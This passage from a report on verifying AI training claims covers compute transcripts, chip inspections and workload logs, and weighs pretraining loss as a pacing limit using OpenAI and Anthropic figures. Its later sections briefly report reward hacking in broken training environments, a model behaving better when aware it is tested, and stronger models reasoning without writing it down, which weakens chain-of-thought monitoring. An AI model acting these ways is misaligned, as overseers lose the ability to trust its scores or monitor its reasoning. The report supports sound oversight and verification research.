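The developer could also prove a running claim, for example that total compute has stayed below a legal threshold.

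Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the developer's costs, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, not including the cost of generating the proofs. Most of the increase comes from making the chips produce bit-for-bit identical results each time they repeat a calculation. For that part, the researchers report an overhead of 1.6–8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. The complete system is still a design. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. They also restrict the first version to pretraining dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. It would not cover a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centres.

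### Searching for undeclared runs

A transcript can show that a run took place, but not that there were no other runs. To rule out other runs, the verifier has to know where the chips are and how they were used over time. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. An international body could therefore count chips as they leave the factory and keep a directory of their owners. Inspectors would visit a random sample of the chips, check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.

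The same kind of calculation that gives the number of segments also gives the number of inspections. Suppose the world has ten million chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP lasting 30 days would occupy about 3,900 of them. If each chip records its weights once every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one hash from the run. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.037% chance of revealing the run, so inspectors would need about 6,300 inspections a month for a 90% chance of detecting it.

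| Size of run to detect | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,600 | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 76,000 | 76 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 764,000 | 764 |

Policing MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would take nearly three times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021 (about 280), and even more if better algorithms forced the limit down. The calculation assumes that chips run at full speed. In practice they run slower, so real runs need more chips and are easier to find. However, Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size of the limit, because weights recorded before a run crosses the limit are not evidence of a violation.

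The directory would also have gaps. Companies bought many chips before anyone had built in the necessary features, and some chips do other work, such as climate modelling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement.

The verifier can use compute accounting for the chips it knows about. It adds up the operations those chips could have performed, subtracts every declared use, and treats the remainder as the largest run that could be hidden on them. A developer with 100,000 chips that each work at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3 could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its declared work accounts for 99% of that, the remaining 2.7 × 10^24 would not quite be enough to pretrain another V3. Where the developer rents its chips, the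 verifier can check the total independently against the cloud provider's own records.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) gives a detailed plan for such accounts. Each company would log every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the user responsible, and the model or the code and datasets involved. Research jobs would carry pointers to any jobs they started, so an auditor could trace the computation that led to a particular model. For inference, the log would record whether the outputs were used in training, which would help a verifier find the synthetic data and teacher outputs that simple counts of training compute leave out.

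The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, sort them by purpose, estimate how much capacity was idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In one example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research that advances capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, but nobody has measured this. An error of 6% would hardly matter when checking whether a company had cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 20%, but a verifier looking for one hidden run needs much greater precision. If the error amounts to 6% of all compute, it leaves 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained in the example of 100,000 chips, which is above the European Union's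 threshold and enough to pretrain V3 nearly five times. The idle chips pose a similar problem, since they account for 7% of the total, or 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the auditor needs evidence that they really were idle.

Equipment on the network could provide some of that evidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes devices that hash all traffic inside a data centre and give the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later demand the underlying data for random intervals, to be examined in a sealed environment. The devices would need guards, cameras and inspections. The draft expresses doubt that totals of training compute are enough to police an agreement, and calls for evidence that identifies every pass through a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also aims to record everything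 that enters and exits a cluster. It leaves others to decide whether the declared work was permissible.

A simpler idea is to make hidden training uneconomic. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes dividing a data centre into small groups of chips and slowing the traffic between them. Frontier training needs fast connections between many chips, so this would make it more expensive. A developer could still train models there, but Lucid Computing claims that training one ten or more times the size of today's largest would cost too much.

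### What each method would authenticate

| Method | Compute | Training data | Pretraining loss | Post-training | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with re-run segments | Yes, for the declared run | Yes, in the sampled segments | Yes, computed from checkpoints | Fine-tuning on fixed data, but not reinforcement learning | Experiments on small models |
| Memorisation tests and data-based seeds | Indirectly, through the amount of data | Large omissions or substitutions | Yes, computed from checkpoints | Not reinforcement learning | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Pythia with up to 1 billion |
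| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Yes, against the published hash | Not a stated aim | Not in the first version | A design, with some overheads reported for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Chip directory and inspections | Whether a large undeclared run took place | No | No | Only if the run is large | A design |
| Workload logs | Yes, divided by purpose | Which datasets a job used | No | The compute it used | A proposal |

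Signing records is closer to ordinary use. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype platform that trains a model and signs a list of the data, settings and results, so that anyone can check whether the list has changed. It handles small tabular and image tasks, and the verifier has to trust the platform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates two methods that work without such trust, proofs of training and tamper-proof monitoring processors, as "requires R&D".

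A cooperative developer could already store transcripts, publish hashes of them as training proceeds, and let an auditor re-run segments and measure the loss on its own premises. This would give the verifier reasonable confidence in the reported pretraining compute, the loss and most of the data list. The reinforcement learning records would remain the weakest, even as developers spend much more compute on that stage.

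If the records leave some of a developer's computing capacity unexplained, the verifier can count it as additional training compute. For example, if a developer declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of the developer's capacity is unexplained, a cautious verifier would treat the model as having used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Even that figure may understate the model's capabilities if the missing operations went into reasoning training, where each operation tends to add more capability.

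## Reading the pretraining loss

The loss a verifier measures from a genuine checkpoint reflects improvements that a count of operations leaves out, such as better data and algorithms. To interpret it, the verifier needs to know what loss to expect from a run of a given size and whether different developers' losses are comparable.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula for predicting loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted

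loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants, which they reported as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since most sentences could continue in more than one way. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and doubling the parameters cuts this term by 21%. B/D^b is the extra loss due to the limited amount of text, and doubling the tokens cuts this term by 18%.

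The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

That run took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a developer has ten times as much compute and enlarges the model and the dataset equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. The model then has 221 billion parameters, it trains on 4.4 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss is

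1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only 0.07. The next tenfold increase would lower it by 0.05.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, using data they reconstructed from a chart in the original paper. The published constants fitted that data poorly, and the published error margins were far too narrow for the number of models Hoffmann and colleagues had trained. The new fit has a higher loss floor and predicts smaller gains from scale.

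| | Original constants | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 10^26 FLOP, divided in the same way | 1.80 | 1.88 |

At 10^26 FLOP, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by 0.08, which is more than the drop either predicts from a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale. Both fits also describe models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods, so a verifier should not apply them to another company's model. It would do better to collect the losses from the developer's own small trial runs, fit the formula to those, and use it to predict the loss of the large run.

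A loss well below the prediction means something besides scale has improved, and the formula can express the improvement as effective compute. If a developer reached a loss of 1.86 with Chinchilla's budget, the run's effective compute would be ten times its actual compute under the original constants. A loss well above the prediction means the run went badly or the developer raised the loss on purpose.

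*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says scaling laws gave regulators rough advance notice of what a new model could do, based on the resources that went into it. It also warns that this notice depended on pretraining scale being the main source of new capabilities.

### What the loss adds to a count of compute

DeepMind used roughly as much compute to train Chinchilla as it had for an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The original formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On the MMLU exam benchmark, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%. A verifier who counted only training operations would have rated the two models about equal.

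A difference of 0.05 can matter because the loss is an average over many easy tokens. Suppose that only one token in a hundred requires reasoning, such as the answer at the end of a calculation. If a better model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on each falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.022. Small differences also compound over long texts. A model whose loss is lower by 0.01 gives a typical 1,000-token passage a probability about 22,000 times higher.

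The whole loss curve is more informative than its last point. A curve that is still falling steeply at the end suggests that the developer could improve the model by training it a little longer. A sudden step often marks a change in the data. Developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of a run (learning-rate decay), which produces a final drop in the loss. If this drop is missing, the model is probably better than its loss suggests.

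### Comparing losses between developers

Two losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text. Code is more repetitive than prose, so models generally have a lower loss on code. Both models should also have the same amount of preceding text, because a longer context makes the next token easier to predict.

Even on identical text, the loss depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this effect:

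bits per byte = (loss per token × tokens) / (0.693 × bytes)

The 0.693 converts nats to bits. Suppose two developers test their models on the same million bytes of text. The first model's tokeniser splits the text into 250,000 tokens and its loss is 1.80 nats per token, which gives 0.649 bits per byte. The second model's tokeniser splits it into 220,000 tokens and its loss is 2.00, which gives 0.635. The second model predicts the text better, although its loss per token is higher.

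The test text also has to be absent from the training data, because a model predicts memorised text unusually well. Accidental leaks will usually make a new model look too strong, and a developer that wants its model to look weak has no reason to train on the test text deliberately. But leaks into the training data of the older models used for comparison make the new model's lead look smaller than it is.

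The safest test set is one that the verifier wrote or bought itself and has kept private. The verifier can replace it with fresh text from time to time if developers keep their old checkpoints, so that those can be measured again. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset for all the leading companies fairly easily.

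Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokeniser, which allowed a direct comparison with OpenAI's models. It reported a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi quotes him as calling Microsoft's access a special case and suggesting bits per byte for other comparisons.

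### OpenAI's disclosure and proposal

Microsoft could make this comparison because Pachocki had just published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies most on losses on code to judge its pretraining, though he concedes they are a poor guide to older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

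The table combines figures from OpenAI with figures the Chinese outlet 机器之心 took from Kaplan's reply. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | — |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | — |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
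| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | — |

Pachocki associates these losses with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI saw what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models with a loss below 0.8. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which loss would bring which ability.

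He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. By the time anyone first uses such models, developers would also need shared standards for testing them and challenging the arguments that they are safe. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not propose a value for the first limit or a date.

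Pachocki gives four caveats:

- Developers use different test sets and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows the floor, the equivalent of E in the Chinchilla formula. Near the floor, small reductions in loss will correspond to large gains in intelligence.

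Even OpenAI's own curve is hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model behind the mathematics results. That is 29% of the avoidable loss if the floor for this code is 0.40, but 58% if it is 0.65. A limit expressed in nats would therefore mean something quite different in each case.

### The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

GPT-4 and o3 differ by less than 0.01 in loss. thezvi notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period. From GPT-4o to o3 alone, the index score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002.

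OpenAI had practical reasons not to scale up pretraining. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have continued the trend of earlier GPT models, but it would probably have used around half of those chips for three months, according to estimates reported by Transformer. Reasoning training was a way to improve models with less compute. On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

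Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, the loss of released models would fall from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to Pachocki's 0.70 in about five months. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is already almost halfway between the two.

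Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automated research, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. 机器之心 relays METR's finding that the loss was falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, while capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed no comparable acceleration. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration in the index to April 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch.

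Capability sped up while the loss was flat, then did not speed up nearly as much when the loss fell. A verifier who converted loss to capability at a single rate would have badly misjudged capability in both periods.

### Whether the acceleration is real

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI has admitted to having little held-out data.

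Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Suppose the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The average over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of about 0.015 nats, a tenth of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Tokens from the same file are not independent, which increases the error, but every model predicts the same text, which reduces the error in comparing them.

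A systematic error is more plausible. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not be adjusted for this. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be about 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and part of the flat stretch would disappear. The correction would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, both of which came after the change. Their losses were almost the same, although o3 was much more capable.

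Leaked text could exaggerate the 2026 drop in loss. Even if OpenAI kept its test files out of the training data, newer models might have trained on later versions of the same code, or on similar code by the same engineers. Microsoft's result is some evidence against this. If MAI-2 never trained on OpenAI's code, its loss of 0.819 shows that a model can get well below GPT-4's loss without leaked text. But leaks could still have lowered the loss of OpenAI's newest models further.

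Anthropic's losses, which it measured on different text, provide a better check.

| Model | Loss in Anthropic's units | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | — |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | — |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
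| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 describes this curve, too, as much steeper in 2026. From August to November, the loss of Anthropic's internal models fell by 0.013, compared with 0.034 in the nearly two years between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two companies are unlikely to have made the same measurement error on different text at the same time, so at least part of the acceleration is probably real.

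The heights of the two curves are not comparable. Each company used its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models are better.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published these figures on 4 December 2026, in the post where he also discussed the modest compute behind most of that year's Claude models. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. There are also some good arguments for using it to pace AI. According to 机器之心, loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky.

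Anthropic's recent models support the claim that loss is informative. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models from Fable 5 onwards, the model with the lower loss has the higher index score. In the remaining pair, the August internal model scores slightly below Opus 5.5 despite a lower loss. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everything about these models was improving at once. thezvi raises the same objection to Pachocki's account of the mathematics results.

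Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit. The most important objection for a verifier is that loss does not reflect the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, but their index scores rise by 10.5 points. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss does not show that it is weak. The verifier in this procedure wants an upper bound, which it can't get from the loss without information about post-training. Loss is more useful for comparing models with similar post-training. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss,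 scored 10 points higher.

Kaplan also argues that a limit would distort the measurement. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A developer could change the learning-rate decay, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Each can raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so raising it costs the developer almost nothing. To lower a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than one of these changes.

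Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice this immediately. Subtler changes are harder to judge, because a company might have honest reasons to change its tokeniser or to train a model to predict several tokens at a time.

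Larsen and colleagues propose that technically competent auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to recover abilities the developer may have hidden. In the Z example, a little training on ordinary text would probably return the loss to a normal level. This would also work if a developer had skipped the learning-rate decay. They accept that some data might worsen the loss in ways that are hard to undo.

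Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If developers could not improve pretraining, they might apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage of training. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in any one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has linked some recent alignment incidents to broken environments.

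Kaplan offers what he calls preliminary evidence that larger pretrained models may be safer. He compares four models that went through the same post-training process. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

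Stronger pretraining can also make a model harder to monitor, because a better base model can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought as the loss falls, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan acknowledges the danger, and IT之家 reports his answer that developers can strengthen the monitoring models in proportion.

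### What the responses add

METR's staff welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra called loss a natural quantity to track and limit. A colleague, speaking personally, was unsure that loss is exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss, but prefer other ways of slowing AI. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit prevented their use. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. A verifier would then see the loss stay constant for months and suddenly fall, and the records of small trial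 runs might be the only warning.

Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. They would track a capability index after post-training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is accelerating AI research and how far humans remain involved. They would also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, to leave time to test it.

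Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, and check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Before a model is released, the evaluators could measure the pretraining loss directly and examine the reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't reflect.

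## Predicting task scores from loss and compute

A verifier who knows the training compute and pretraining loss must then convert them into task scores. The most direct way is to study small models that the developer built with the same design and data as the large one. Small models need so little compute that a developer can train a dozen or more, score them all on the task, and extend the trend to the large model's compute.

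Extrapolating test scores directly is risky because small models often do no better than guessing on a hard test. Their accuracy then looks flat and provides no evidence of where it will start to rise. The loss on the correct answers usually falls steadily even while accuracy is at chance, so many researchers predict that loss first, then convert it into accuracy.

### The two-step method

The first step predicts the task loss, which is the loss on a test's correct answers. Researchers show each small model a question followed by the right answer and average −ln p over the answer alone. They then fit a curve, with the same shape as the Chinchilla formula, that predicts task loss from compute or from model size and token count.

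The second step fits a curve, usually an S-shaped sigmoid, that maps task loss to accuracy. Accuracy stays near chance while the task loss is high, rises steeply as the loss falls through a middle range, and levels off near 100%.

Suppose a test has four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%, and the small models give these two curves (the constants are invented):

task loss = 0.40 + 1.20 × (C / 10^20)^−0.12

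accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(8 × (task loss − 0.90)))

The developer trained small models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and the verifier wants a forecast for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The last column uses a second sigmoid, which replaces 8 with 6.5 and 0.90 with 0.85.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy | Accuracy with the second sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.60 | 25.3% | 25.6% |
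| 10^21 | 1.31 | 27.7% | 28.6% |
| 10^22 | 1.09 | 38.4% | 38.0% |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 0.80 | 77.1% | 68.9% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, scores like those of the small models have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The two sigmoids differ by at most one point on the small models, which is too little to tell which is right, but their forecasts for the large model differ by eight points. The solution is to include at least one model large enough to score well above chance.

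Errors in the predicted task loss also carry over to the predicted score. If the large model's task loss turned out 5% lower than predicted, its accuracy would be 82% instead of 77%. At 10^26 FLOP, where the curve is flatter, the same relative error would change the score by less than two points.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made from smaller models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from runs with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from runs with at most 1/1,000 of the compute, and recorded this forecast before GPT-4's training finished.

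For HumanEval, OpenAI went straight from compute to a transformed score:

average of −ln(pass rate) = a × C^−k

Suppose the average negative log (base e) of the pass rate is 2.0 for a group of equally hard problems, which is a pass rate of about 14%. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts that average by about 29%, a thousand times more compute brings it down to 0.71, or a pass rate of 49%.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It reported very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The omission matters to a verifier because the method can't predict performance on tasks that only a large model can do. A small model that never solves a problem has a measured pass rate of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. The report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which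 larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Meta used the two-step method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fitted the first curve to models trained with at most 10^22 FLOP, about 1/3,800 of the large model's compute. For the second curve, it added its Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the models used for the first. The forecast for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, was slightly too low.

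The older models considerably shortened the extrapolation, because the largest Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the second curve had to extend beyond that by a factor of only about 45 in compute. A verifier inspecting a company's first large model would have no comparable earlier model to use.

### Tests on open models

Academic groups have tested the approach on models they trained themselves or whose training is public. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of two larger runs to within 0.7%, using experiments that took about 1/300 as much compute.

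They then related that loss, measured on ordinary web text, to the average error rate over 17 tests:

average error = c − k × e^(−g × loss)

The constants c, k and g come from a fit that used about 1/20 of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The fit predicted that model's average error to within 0.05% of its value. For a smaller model trained on far more text, the prediction was off by 3.6%.

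Single tests were much harder to predict. Across three training datasets and four tests, the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed the true error rate by between 2% and 82%. A forecast that is too high on one test can cancel one that is too low on another, so the average can be accurate even when every individual forecast is wrong. An accurate average is therefore of little help to a verifier who is worried about one dangerous skill.

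The 0.05% error also depended on including one 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues removed it, the error rose to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tests because a 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance on them, and few tests of dangerous skills would meet that criterion.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict models' scores on individual tests. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four different amounts of text. Training all 16 took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder.

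The tests were multiple-choice. Researchers computed the model's loss on the full text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer, instead of having the model pick a letter.

| Test | Questions | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
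| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts for the two ARC tests were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a verifier because it understates a model's capabilities. This may be because the fitted formula leaves too little room for improvement as models grow. In the ARC-Challenge curve, the part of the task loss that depends on model size shrinks from about 0.20 at 190 million parameters to 0.01 at 7 billion, so the formula predicts almost no further gain from a larger model, whereas the real models kept improving.

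Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small ladder models. Tests with noisier loss tended to have worse accuracy forecasts, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model. A verifier could run this check before trusting a forecast, but it can miss a poor one, since the loss on ARC-Challenge was only moderately noisy.

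Training the ladder with less compute isn't worth the loss in accuracy. Cutting its compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the same models for longer. The full ladder also gave rough forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, but with larger errors.

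The method also worked poorly when the models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. On MMLU, models as small as those on the ladder do no better than chance in this format, so the researchers had to fit the second curve to checkpoints from the first half of one large model's training run and the first quarter of the other's. They then predicted the large models' MMLU scores to within half a point.

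### Whether the middle step is necessary

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues that a simple law can predict accuracy directly from training compute, so forecasts don't need to estimate loss first. Such a law would suit a verifier who has chip logs but no access to the model.

Bhagia and colleagues had less success with a direct formula based on model size and token count. It gave worse forecasts than the two-step method on four of their eight tests, and on one of those four, model size had no effect in the fitted formula. They had only 16 finished models to fit the direct formula's seven constants, but could use about 1,400 checkpoints to fit the second curve of the two-step method. The comparison therefore partly reflects the difference in available data.

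Which loss to use is also unsettled. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text, the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 10.4 points to 0.9 on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.2 to 3.7 on HellaSwag. They could tell which loss worked better only because they already knew the true scores, whereas a verifier making a real forecast would have to choose a loss before knowing them.

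### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run, including those left out of the 17. On 18 of them (39%), the score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, jumped after a flat stretch, or fell as the loss improved.

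This is not a failure rate for the two-step method. Some of the jumps may be sigmoids that the second curve can describe, and Lourie and colleagues counted them as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some tests without a trend may have been too hard for all of them. But a verifier using small models and a demanding test would face the same difficulty, and would have no basis for a forecast without a clear trend in those models.

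The choice of text for measuring loss can also mislead. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, measuring loss first on C4's web text and then on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the two groups of models fell on the same curve when loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on code, the C4 models appeared much better, scoring higher despite a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which dataset looked better.

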